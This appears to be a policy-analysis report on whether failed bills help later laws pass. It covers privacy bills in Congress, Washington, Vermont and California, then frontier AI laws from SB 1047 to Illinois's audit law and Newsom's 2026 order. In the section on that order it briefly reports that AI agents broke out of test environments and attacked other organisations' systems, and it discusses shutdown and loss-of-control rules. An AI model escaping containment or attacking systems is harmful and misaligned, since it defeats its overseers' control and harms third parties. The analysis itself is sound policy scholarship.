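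The full House never voted on the bill. Nancy Pelosi, who controlled the schedule as Speaker and represented San Francisco, objected that it did not guarantee Californians the protections of their own state law. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee in charge, thought its enforcement was too weak. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) cites a privacy lawyer, David Saunders, who also blames lawmakers from California and other states that wanted to keep their own laws.

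Cantwell wrote the next version herself, with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee. Their American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 kept the strict limit on collecting data and the right to sue. To win over Republicans, the sponsors dropped the 2022 bill's civil rights provisions, which would have made companies check their algorithms for harm, from the last draft. Civil rights groups, which had been allies, then turned against the bill. Its main opponents, the House Republican leaders, still opposed it, partly because it let people sue. That June the committee abruptly cancelled its meeting to consider the bill, Feiner reported in *A meeting to consider a bipartisan privacy bill just crumbled*.

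House Republicans wrote the third bill, the SECURE Data Act, without Democrats. John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced it on April 22, 2026. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero trace it to a working group set up the year before (*SECURE Data Act*). The table draws on Fitzgerald's testimony and on *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026) by ITIF, a think tank that favours a single national law.

| | 2022 bill | 2024 bill, last draft | 2026 bill |
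|---|---|---|---|
| Data a company may collect | What it needs to provide a product or service | Same | What is reasonably necessary for any purpose it has disclosed |
| Consent before using sensitive data | Required | Required | Required |
| One setting to opt out of all data transfers | Required | Required | A study of the idea |
| Checks on algorithms for harm | Required | None | None |
| Private lawsuits | Some | Some | None |
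| State privacy laws | Overridden, with a list of exceptions | Overridden, with a list of exceptions | Overridden if they relate to anything in the bill |

After two failures, the proposal had lost most of its distinctive duties and was still not close to passing. Cameron found that when Congress passed a vetoed bill again, it usually made concessions to the president who had vetoed it. The 2026 bill instead moved away from the position of Pelosi and Cantwell, who had objected that the 2022 bill was too weak. A different group with different aims wrote the 2026 bill, and the earlier defeats don't explain much of the dilution.

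The 2026 bill got a subcommittee hearing on June 3. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that Democrats attacked the bill's effect on state laws and two Republicans raised doubts about consent. Kat Cammack asked whether people should have to opt in before companies collect their data, and Cliff Bentz questioned what consent means online when people like him click "yes" automatically. By September, the experts Quinlan interviewed thought a federal law was very unlikely that year. In the November elections, Democrats won the Senate and were on course to take the House. In *Democrats win Congress*, Rijo (2026) expects state privacy laws to survive and probably multiply, because Democrats can now block a federal override but can't pass their own bill without 60 Senate votes and President Trump's signature. The SECURE Data Act will expire on January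 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

State privacy laws seem to have made a federal privacy law harder to pass, although state chemicals laws helped produce the federal chemicals law of 2016. In both cases, companies wanted Congress to replace a patchwork of state rules. But each state law also gives that state's members of Congress a reason to oppose a weaker federal law that would override it. Suppose no state has a privacy law and companies will support a federal one at up to 4 on the line used earlier. Every member who wants some protection prefers 4 to 0. A few large states then pass laws at 7. Companies may now support a federal law at 5 to escape the patchwork, but members from those states will reject anything below 7 that overrides their own rules, so no bill satisfies both groups.

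EPIC disliked that the 2022 and 2024 bills would preempt state laws, but it supported them because it thought the bills' rules were mostly stronger than the states'. It considers the 2026 bill worse than no federal law. If the example is right, the early federal failures made later passage less likely by giving states time to act, and left people in the strictest states better protected than a weak national law would have.

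### Seven years of failure in Washington State

Reuven Carlyle, a Democratic state senator from Seattle, introduced the Washington Privacy Act in 2019. It would have let people correct and delete their data and opt out of targeted advertising, and required companies to get consent before collecting sensitive data. Only the state attorney general could have enforced it. GeekWire's *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation* reports that the state Senate passed the bill 46 to 1 and that Microsoft endorsed it. Many people assumed it would pass because Democrats controlled the whole state government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington State Fails to Enact Privacy Act* (2019). But members of the House proposed stronger rules, including on facial recognition, and the bill missed its deadline.

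The main dispute was over a private right of action, which would let people sue companies themselves. EPIC argues that attorneys general have too little money and staff to enforce a privacy law alone. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, argues that lawsuits punish companies when the aim should be to get them to comply. In 2020 the Washington State House considered penalties of up to $50,000 for each violation, or $100,000 for an intentional one (Akin Gump's *Washington State Lawmakers Divided Over Private Right of Action and Other Relief*). It passed a version that allowed private lawsuits by 56 to 41 (IAPP's *Washington Privacy Act fails for second time*), but negotiators from the two chambers couldn't agree.

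In 2021 the Senate passed a new version by 48 to 1. According to Halpert and Kersul's *The Washington Privacy Act goes 0 for 3*, House Speaker Laurie Jinkins refused to bring it to a vote unless it let people sue. Drew Hansen, a committee chair, proposed a compromise letting people seek a court order against a company. Most business groups objected, and the American Civil Liberties Union and consumer groups held out for a stronger right to sue. Carlyle, who had rejected private lawsuits in the two previous years, now urged businesses to accept the compromise. Halpert and Kersul think the Senate's version might have passed the House if Jinkins had allowed a vote, though Kersul worked for TechNet.

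Representative Shelley Kloba has introduced a stricter bill that would allow private lawsuits every year since, and none has reached the House floor. In August 2026 the state attorney general again asked for a privacy law. Kloba told GeekWire that she might accept private lawsuits for some violations and leave the rest to the attorney general.

On the simple line, the House's refusal makes no sense, because someone who wants a law at 10 should prefer 4 to nothing. It makes more sense if House Democrats expected a law at 4 to make a law at 10 harder to pass. Carlyle thinks they rejected a good bill because it wasn't perfect. Either way, fear of lock-in can itself cause negotiations to break down. Seven years after Carlyle's first attempt, Washington has enacted neither his bill nor Kloba's.

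### How the failed bill became a model

Virginia passed a law closely based on Carlyle's bill in March 2021. Fitzgerald, citing a Reuters investigation, told Congress that a technology company's lobbyist had encouraged a Virginia legislator to introduce it. Other states followed. Francis (2025), in *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, counted 19 states with comprehensive laws by the end of 2025 and found that every law except California's used the Washington framework. Those 18 laws covered about 108 million people, and California's covered 39 million.

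By the definition used here, each of these laws is a successor to a failed bill, though almost none passed in the state where that bill failed. Measured by later passage, the Washington Privacy Act is therefore one of the most successful failed bills on record. It also contradicts d'Urso's finding that language from failed immigration bills seldom turned up in successful ones. But the later laws passed because of the text and the people who promoted it, not because the bill had failed. Virginia's legislators passed their version while Washington's were still arguing over the third attempt, and they would probably have found the text just as useful if Washington had already enacted it.

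Most of the state laws that copied the Washington framework are weak by campaigners' standards. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *State of Privacy 2025* (2025) scored all 19 state privacy laws on criteria such as limits on data collection and enforcement. California scored highest, with 69 points and a B+. Virginia got an F with 11 points, and eight other states got Fs with scores between 4 and 18. The median for the 18 laws on the Washington framework was 19. EPIC wants strict rules and chose the criteria, so the grades are a better guide to how the laws rank than to how much good any of them does.

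Industry lobbied hard to spread the model. The Markup, a news site cited by EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund, counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms that represented big technology companies and their allies in 31 states in 2021 and 2022. In Kentucky, Senator Whitney Westerfield, a Republican who had introduced a stronger bill, later said that the state's chamber of commerce, informed by companies such as Amazon and AT&T, had demanded that it not advance. The law Kentucky passed in 2024 followed the Washington framework and scored 14.

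Copying can lock in a low standard even if no legislator thinks the problem is solved. Starting from an existing text saves a state months of drafting, and companies can say they already comply with it elsewhere. Each new copy also makes a stricter bill look more like an outlier. Legislators who copy SB 53 may face the same pressure over AI. If the SECURE Data Act had passed, a privacy framework that one state had repeatedly turned down would have become the most that any state could require. ITIF praises the bill for following the consensus among state laws, and DLA Piper's *Comprehensive federal privacy legislation introduced* (2026) traces it to the Washington and Virginia models.

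But we don't know what the copying states would have done without a template. Kentucky might have passed Westerfield's bill, or nothing. Iowa, Tennessee and Utah, which scored the lowest, probably wouldn't have written a law like California's on their own. Without the template, states like these might have passed no law instead of a weak one.

### States that went beyond the model

The scores are some evidence against lock-in. Seventeen states adopted the framework after Virginia, and 13 of their laws scored higher than Virginia's. The seven laws passed in 2023 averaged 17 points, while the seven passed in 2024 averaged 27. If the weak template had fixed the standard, later laws should have scored about the same as Virginia's.

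Maryland's 2024 law, which scored 52, allows companies to collect only what they need to provide the product or service a customer requests, and bans the sale of sensitive data. Fitzgerald says that Maryland based the collection limit on the federal bill of 2022. So a failed federal bill also supplied text for a state law, in this case for a strong duty. Connecticut's attorney general has since recommended that his state adopt Maryland's rule.

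States have also amended their existing laws. Francis lists nine that did so in 2025, eight of them with laws based on the Washington framework. Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* found that the year's changes made the requirements on companies stricter, particularly for sensitive data and data about children and teenagers. Virginia, Maryland, Connecticut, New Hampshire and Delaware passed more amendments in 2026, and even Virginia now bans the sale of some sensitive data.

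A weak law can also give legislators something to build on. Carlyle's bill let people opt out of automated profiling that leads to legal or similarly important decisions about them, and states that copied the bill kept this right. The states with laws on automated decisions built them on top of their privacy laws, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told GeekWire, but Washington has no such privacy law to build on.

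States have strengthened their privacy laws by adding categories of sensitive data, new rights and new duties, but they have mostly left enforcement unchanged. Almost none lets people sue over ordinary violations. The right to sue divided Washington's legislature, and the model seems to have kept it out of other states' laws. Lock-in may therefore affect some parts of a law and not others. However, companies fight the right to sue harder than any other provision, so states might have left it out even without a model to copy.

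Washington State did pass a strong law on health data, the My Health My Data Act of 2023. It requires consent before a company collects health data it doesn't need for a service, requires separate written permission to sell health data, and lets people sue. The Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion the year before, which made many people worry about records from period-tracking apps and clinic visits. Carlyle had also left the Senate by the time the act passed.

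The earlier defeats may have helped Washington get a stronger health data law, since companies could not say that an existing privacy law already covered the problem. Connecticut passed a comprehensive privacy law in 2022 and still added protections for health data in 2023, so having a weaker law evidently did not prevent the addition. But Connecticut's version leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The defeats also left Washington with no general law for other data.

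### A veto in Vermont

Vermont's experience is much closer to that of SB 1047 and SB 53. In 2024 Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, was the first governor to veto a comprehensive privacy bill, and legislators failed to override him. LexisNexis' *Consumer privacy remains focus for state legislators* reports that in his veto message he told legislators to adopt Connecticut's law instead, partly for "regional consistency". On June 16, 2026, he signed a bill that largely adopted Connecticut's law. The table uses the comparison in Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*.

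| Vetoed bill of 2024 | Law of 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Companies may collect only what they need for the product or service | Companies may collect what is necessary and proportionate for purposes they have disclosed | Weakened |
| No sale of sensitive data | No sale without consent | Weakened |
| Limited private lawsuits | Only the attorney general can enforce the law | Dropped |
| Design rules to protect children online | A separate law, passed in 2025 | Kept |

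The legislature also declared that it would consider allowing private lawsuits if the attorney general did not get enough money to enforce the law. The declaration isn't binding, but it gives supporters a reason to raise the issue again.

This is sequential bargaining as Cameron described it. The governor stated his terms, and the legislature eventually met them. Scott would presumably have signed a copy of Connecticut's law in 2024. The veto delayed passage by two years, but Connecticut strengthened its law in that time, and Vermont copied the newer version. Vermont's law includes a right to question some automated decisions and a duty to assess the effects of profiling, and the Future of Privacy Forum ranks it among the broadest in the country.

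New Hampshire instead passed a law close to Connecticut's in 2024 and amended it in 2026. Its residents have had protection since January 2025, while Vermont's will wait until January 2028. The delay has probably given Vermont a somewhat stronger law, but New Hampshire has three more years of protection and can keep strengthening its law.

### Ballot threats in California

California passed its two best-known privacy laws after campaigners threatened to put stricter rules on the ballot. The first was State Senator Jackie Speier's SB 1. Speier had spent several years trying to make financial companies get permission before sharing customers' data. Banks and insurers defeated her earlier bills in the Assembly, and SB 1 also stalled there in the early summer of 2003. By then Chris Larsen, who ran an online lender called E-Loan, was paying for a signature drive to put a stricter measure before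 voters in March 2004. The main financial companies dropped their opposition in August, and SB 1 became law within weeks.

SB 1 required banks to get a customer's permission before sharing data with unrelated companies, but they only had to offer a chance to opt out before sharing it with many of their own affiliates. Federal courts later struck down part of the affiliate rule because it conflicted with federal law.

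A ballot threat works by changing what happens if the bill fails. Suppose, on a scale of strictness, that companies want no law, at 0, and campaigners have the signatures for a measure at 8 with a 60% chance of passing. If the companies fight it, they can expect a result of 4.8, and paying for the campaign is as bad for them as one more point of strictness. They should therefore accept any bill up to 5.8. The campaigners also expect 4.8 from a vote and would have to pay for their own campaign, so a bill at 5 suits both sides. Without the measure, the companies would have fought any bill above 0.

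That calculation does not depend on how often a bill has failed before. The timing in 2003 also suggests that the threat mattered more than the failures, because the same legislature that had blocked SB 1 passed it a few months later, with no election in between. However, Governor Gray Davis faced a recall vote that October, which gave him his own reasons to sign a popular bill. The failures may have contributed indirectly, since Larsen had little reason to pay for a ballot measure until it was clear that the legislature would not act, and Speier's earlier bills had provided text that was ready to pass.

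In 2018, the threat of a ballot measure led California to pass a privacy law without years of failed bills beforehand. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, spent about $3 million on a measure that would have given Californians broad rights over their data, and more than 600,000 people signed the petition for it. He offered to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed an acceptable law by June 28, the withdrawal deadline. Legislators replaced the text of a stalled bill on internet providers with a new privacy law and passed it with no votes against, and the governor signed it that same day.

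Three months earlier, news had broken that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The scandal made the measure more likely to win. But people in every state heard about it, and only California passed a comprehensive privacy law that year.

Speier's bills before 2003 and the Washington Privacy Act failed for years with no ballot measure behind them. California's 2018 law passed in about a week, after hardly any failures, under the threat of a ballot measure. Four cases are few, and people remember the threats that succeeded, but these cases suggest that the threat of a ballot measure contributed more to passage than earlier failures did.

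The law was also weaker than Mactaggart's measure, because it allowed private lawsuits only over certain data breaches, whereas the measure would have let people sue over any violation. Companies had another reason to prefer the law. California's legislature can amend an ordinary law by majority vote, but can't amend a law made by voters unless the measure allows it.

Mactaggart went back to the ballot in 2020, and 56% of voters approved a measure that strengthened the law. It added a right to correct data, protections for sensitive data and a new privacy agency. It also allowed the legislature to make further changes only if they served the measure's purpose of protecting privacy, which makes the law easier to strengthen than to weaken. The original law did not lock in a low standard, but strengthening it required a wealthy sponsor in a state that allows such measures.

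Other states have not copied California's law the way they copied Washington's bill. Francis suggests that lobbying for the Washington framework is one reason. Another may be that California kept changing its law through two ballot campaigns, amendments and regulations, so other states never had a stable text to copy.

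## Frontier AI bills from SB 1047 to the Illinois audit law

In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law requiring the largest AI developers to undergo a yearly outside audit. California's SB 1047 would have required this too, but Newsom vetoed it. In the 21 months between the veto and the Illinois law, California passed a weaker law, SB 53, and New York's governor cut back a stronger bill to resemble SB 53. The three states' laws apply to mostly the same few companies, so we can follow each of SB 1047's duties from one text to the next.

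### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with some expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down quickly, and write a safety plan that included tests for "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer would also have had to publish the plan, with trade secrets removed, and follow it.

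The strictest duty would have barred developers from releasing a trained model, or putting it to ordinary use inside the company, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From January 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general, who could have sued them. The bill would have protected employees who reported dangers and required companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

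People disagreed about how demanding SB 1047 was. The blogger thezvi wrote after the veto that its safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. That fairly describes much of the bill, but not its limit on release. A company with a poor safety plan could have broken the law even if it followed the plan exactly.

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto takes 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, so the bill was six votes short in the Assembly. Most of the other bills Newsom vetoed that year had passed with enough votes for an override.

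### Newsom's reasons

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz complained that its liability provisions would stifle small companies. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher who had founded a start-up, argued that the bill would harm American innovation.

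In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He also complained that it applied strict standards to large models even when used for basic tasks, and took no account of whether a system handled sensitive data or critical decisions. He did not specifically object to the audits, the shutdown capability or the liability, and he wrote that consequences for "bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

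Wiener could not learn much from this about which duties to give up. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, he complained that the governor's criticisms conflicted with each other, and that he would have welcomed them while there was still time to change the bill. If he was right, Newsom could have reduced the uncertainty that leads to vetoes in the bargaining models by talking to Wiener earlier.

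SB 53 did not meet the objections Newsom gave when he vetoed SB 1047, but he signed it anyway. It still covers only very large models, whatever people use them for, and it puts most of its duties on an even narrower group of companies. The veto message was therefore a poor guide to what he would accept. Vermont's governor, by contrast, told legislators which state's privacy law to copy, and they eventually did. Newsom's main reasons for the veto may have been different from those he stated. Jim Steyer, founder of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, said of Newsom's decision on SB 53 that he "needs money from the tech industry". A governor under such pressure would care more about how much a bill cost the companies than about which models it covered.

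### The expert report and SB 53

Fortune (2024) reported that Li, one of the bill's most vocal opponents, would lead the expert group Newsom announced with the veto. The group published its report in June 2025 and recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies would design their own safety practices and outsiders would check them. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, most of the recommendations resembled the policies Newsom had vetoed, but the report contained no serious discussion of legal liability.

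Wiener had introduced SB 53 early in 2025 as a narrow bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He later revised it to follow the report more closely, according to *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran 2025). Those revisions expanded the bill that summer, but it shrank again in the last weeks before it passed.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 before its last amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
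| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $100 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Outside audits | From 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | Yes | No | No |

The two $100 million figures measure different things, training spending and revenue. SB 1047 would have fully covered a start-up that spent a billion dollars of its investors' money training a model before selling anything, but SB 53 requires such a company only to publish basic information about the model. SB 53 also addresses more extreme harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, twice the damage figure in SB 1047.

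SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and, before releasing a new model, report how they assessed catastrophic risk. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. Most of the companies were already publishing something like this, though inconsistently. The law made their voluntary commitments binding and extended them to developers that had published less, such as xAI, which had been criticized for its lack of safety reporting. But when the legislature removed the audits, it removed most of the law's means of verifying compliance. Transformer concluded that the state would depend almost entirely on insiders to learn that a company had broken its own rules.

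OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against even this version, and Anthropic was the only major developer to support it openly. OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the advocacy group Encode and had helped sponsor SB 1047 in an earlier job, said that some of the critics were "just never going to be happy".

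Other critics of SB 1047 did change their position. Tran names Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, the Harvard researcher Ben Brooks and the former White House adviser Dean Ball among those who praised SB 53. Ball doubted that it dealt with what most Americans worried about, but said this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

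### New York's bill before and after amendment

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and in that respect it was much closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 is. It also set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, only after legislative leaders agreed to replace most of the text. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, a comparison of the three states by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, shows that the amended act is close to SB 53, with nearly the same definitions and the same $500 million revenue threshold. The amendments removed the limit on release and changed the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The act takes effect in January 2027.

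New York therefore ended up, without a veto, with a law much like California's. Its governors often agree to sign a bill in return for the legislature's promise to amend it, which lets them get a concession with little risk that bargaining will break down. If California had the same custom, Newsom and Wiener might have reached their compromise in 2024, a year earlier than they did.

New York is also the best evidence that SB 53 held down standards elsewhere. Hochul had a stronger bill awaiting her signature, but she could cite California's weaker law, and companies could argue that one set of rules was better than two. She might have weakened the bill anyway, since the industry lobbied governors in both states. But California's law gave her finished text to use instead, much as Virginia's privacy law did for other states.

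### Illinois brings back the audit

The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. He said states had to act because the federal government was "unwilling to step in".

Most of the law follows the California model, including the $500 million threshold and the definition of catastrophic risk. Its main addition is a requirement that every large frontier developer hire an independent auditor each year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. The law sets rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing the results. It also requires developers to send monthly updates to employees who have raised a concern through the internal channel.

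The table compares each state's law with SB 1047. "Restored" means that SB 53 dropped or weakened a duty and the later law brought it back.

| Duty in SB 1047 | California's SB 53 | New York's act as amended | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan and follow it | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Test models for catastrophic risk | Weakened: developers report how they assess the risk | Weakened in the same way | Weakened in the same way |
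| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Be able to shut a model down | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Dropped | Dropped | Restored from 2028 |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Weakened: usually 15 days | Restored | Restored |
| Protect whistleblowers | Kept | Dropped | Kept, with extra duties |
| Accept liability for catastrophic harm | Dropped: fines only for breaking the law's own rules | Dropped in the same way | Dropped in the same way |
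| Check what large computing customers are training (cloud companies) | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

SB 53 kept two of SB 1047's nine duties, and the Illinois law kept or restored four. The four still missing include the two that would probably have constrained developers most, liability and the limit on release.

The restored audit is also weaker than the original. Under SB 1047, auditors would have checked whether a company had taken reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. Illinois auditors will check compliance with a law that lets each company write most of its own safety plan, so a company with a lax plan could pass easily. The first audits will start two years later than they would have under SB 1047, but two years earlier than under the draft of SB 53 that still included them.

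On the other hand, one state can restore a duty for the whole country. A privacy law mainly protects the residents of the state that passes it, but an audit of OpenAI in Illinois tells people in California much the same as an audit in California would. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice. Illinois legislators also protected the audit against a weaker federal rule. Like California and New York, Illinois lets companies comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous as its own. (This would not stop Congress from overriding the state law altogether.)

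### Newsom's order of September 2026

California acted next on September 9, 2026, when Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed two laws about AI auditors. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), SB 813 creates a system for approving organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of auditors and standards for their independence. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

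Nine days later he issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Some news coverage described it as ordering new AI safety rules, but it puts no duty on any company. It binds a state agency, the Government Operations Agency, which must carry out the two auditor laws by deadlines in May and December 2027. The agency also had until November 16, 2026, to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. Newsom asked it to consider four in particular:

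- placing approved auditors inside large developers' laboratories
- having outsiders verify the safety plans and risk assessments that companies file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover cases in which developers lose control of a model

Two years after vetoing SB 1047, which would have required audits and a way to shut models down, Newsom was asking how to put both in place. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) attributes his "change of tune" to public alarm. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could kill everyone.

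The recommendations went further than the order had asked. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It should also be able to order emergency shutdowns of models and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to shut down their models, but it would not have given the state the power to order a shutdown or limit recursive self-improvement.

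Legislators introduced bills on December 7. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, which her office summarises in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), would amend SB 53. Large developers would have to accept evaluators chosen by the state. All frontier developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. They would also have to report incidents within 24 hours, or one hour if lives were in immediate danger. The emergency services office could issue emergency orders. The bill would also define large developers as those that spend over $100 million a year on frontier AI research, which would cover well-funded start-ups with no revenue. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports a separate package that includes a temporary ban on self-improving AI and emergency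 shutdown plans.

### Whether the weak law held back stronger rules

Nine months after SB 53, Illinois passed a stronger version, and within fifteen months of signing SB 53, Newsom had endorsed state powers that even SB 1047 lacked. If SB 53 had made legislators feel they had dealt with the problem, we would expect them to have moved on to other subjects. For audits and incident reporting, the record so far looks much more like successive strengthening than lock-in.

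SB 53 may even have helped later bills, in two ways. It gave their sponsors a text to amend, so AB 1 can add evaluators and emergency powers to definitions that are already law. Its supporters also expected it to produce information. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by staff from several research organisations, warns that legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but that waiting leaves people exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and argues that the act "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

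The law seems to have produced less evidence than its supporters hoped. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met SB 53's reporting threshold, and that much of what the public knows came from companies' voluntary reports. But because of the incidents, this gap became an argument for a stronger law, much as telling people that the nudge had only a small effect kept up support for the carbon tax.

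The case for lock-in is that some duties have not come back. No state has revived the limit on release, and liability for catastrophic harm is missing from all three laws, the governor's summary of the November recommendations, and Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1. Most state privacy laws similarly lack the right to sue. Developers can still face ordinary lawsuits, though, and their published safety plans might help a court decide what reasonable care means.

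For testing, current laws require developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk, but the state doesn't decide which tests are good enough. The November recommendations would change that. All of the Californian proposals could still fail, and until one passes, frontier developers in California have the basic safety duties that SB 53 set in 2025.

Some supporters of the current laws would be content with that for now. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the generally pro-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Lock-in depends on whether people who hold this view will support a next step once companies have organised themselves around the first one. AI companies have had to comply with SB 53 only since January 2026, so they do not yet have much stake in keeping it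 as it is.

### Whether the veto helped

Tran's claim that SB 53's success "was shaped by an earlier failure" is reasonable. The veto led directly to the expert report, which let Newsom sign a bill based on advice he had requested. That is easier for a governor than reversing a decision. Li's role probably made it harder for the industry to dismiss the recommendations as the work of activists.

The campaign also left an organised group of supporters. In the statement on the veto, Wiener said the debate had "dramatically advanced the issue of AI safety" and that the coalition's work would continue to produce results. Calvin said the bill had "inspired a national movement". One of SB 1047's three sponsors, a youth group then called Encode Justice, now sponsors AB 1 under the name Encode AI, so at least part of the coalition lasted. But another sponsor, Teri Olle of Economic Security California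 Action, said the veto "forfeits our country's most promising opportunity" to put guardrails on AI.

These claims are compatible because Wiener and Calvin were describing what the campaign achieved, while Olle was describing what was lost because of the veto. Youth groups and Hollywood actors joined the campaign before Newsom decided whether to sign the bill, and they would have been just as experienced and well connected if he had signed it. Of the benefits usually credited to the failed bill, only the expert report clearly came from the veto. Its main use was to persuade Newsom, which would have been unnecessary if he had been willing to sign SB 1047.

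Companies' acceptance is harder to interpret. Anthropic went from cautious support for SB 1047 to open support for SB 53, and several critics of the first bill praised the second. This must be partly because SB 53 requires less. SB 1047 may also have made SB 53 look moderate by comparison, but not enough to win over OpenAI, Meta or Google. By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both said they would commit to outside monitoring, but Kuang reports this alongside a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a slowdown in AI development. The break-outs and the speed of AI progress are a more plausible explanation for these commitments than a bill that had failed two years before.

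Several other causes could have produced the same sequence of laws, and the dates help to separate them.

| Possible cause | SB 53, September 2025 | Illinois law, July 2026 | Newsom's order, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable AI models | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| The break-outs and hacking incidents | Too late | Mostly too late | Strong |
| Public opinion | Weak, since polls already favoured SB 1047 | Plausible | Strong, because alarm had grown |
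| An earlier law to copy | None on frontier AI | Strong | Illinois already required audits |
| The experts' report | Strong | Indirect, through SB 53 | Indirect, through SB 53 |

The incidents that alarmed Newsom came to light mainly over the summer of 2026, after Illinois legislators had sent their bill to Pritzker on June 26. They can explain the order and the bills of December, but not much of the Illinois audit. SB 53 explains the audit better, which means Illinois benefited from the passage of a weak law rather than the failure of a strong bill. By June, California's law had been in force for months without driving AI companies away, so Illinois needed to defend only the parts it added.

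Public opinion explains the early part of the sequence less well than it may seem to. Wiener's office cited polls showing overwhelming bipartisan support for SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it anyway. By late 2026, people probably cared more about AI. A governor who may run for president in 2028 can risk disappointing voters on a subject they rarely think about, but not on one that has been in the headlines for weeks.

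If Wiener had proposed something like SB 53 in 2024, Newsom might have signed it, and the law would have taken effect a year earlier. But without a stronger bill for comparison, the industry might have fought it as fiercely as it fought SB 1047. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, audits would have begun in January 2026, before the incidents. Other states might then have copied a much stricter model, or waited to see how it worked.

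New York and Illinois don't show what would have happened in California without the veto. Both passed laws about as strong as SB 53 or stronger without first having a frontier AI bill vetoed, which is mild evidence that a state doesn't need a defeat first. But their legislators had watched the fight over SB 1047 and could borrow from everything that came out of it. If a failed bill helps every state equally, comparing states won't reveal its effect.

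California's next law will be no easier to interpret. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide on AB 1. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and that trust depends on verification. If he signs a law that restores the audits and the shutdown duty, either the change of governor or the new set of incidents could explain the result, even if the 2024 veto had no effect.

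## Other AI bills that were vetoed, stalled or blocked

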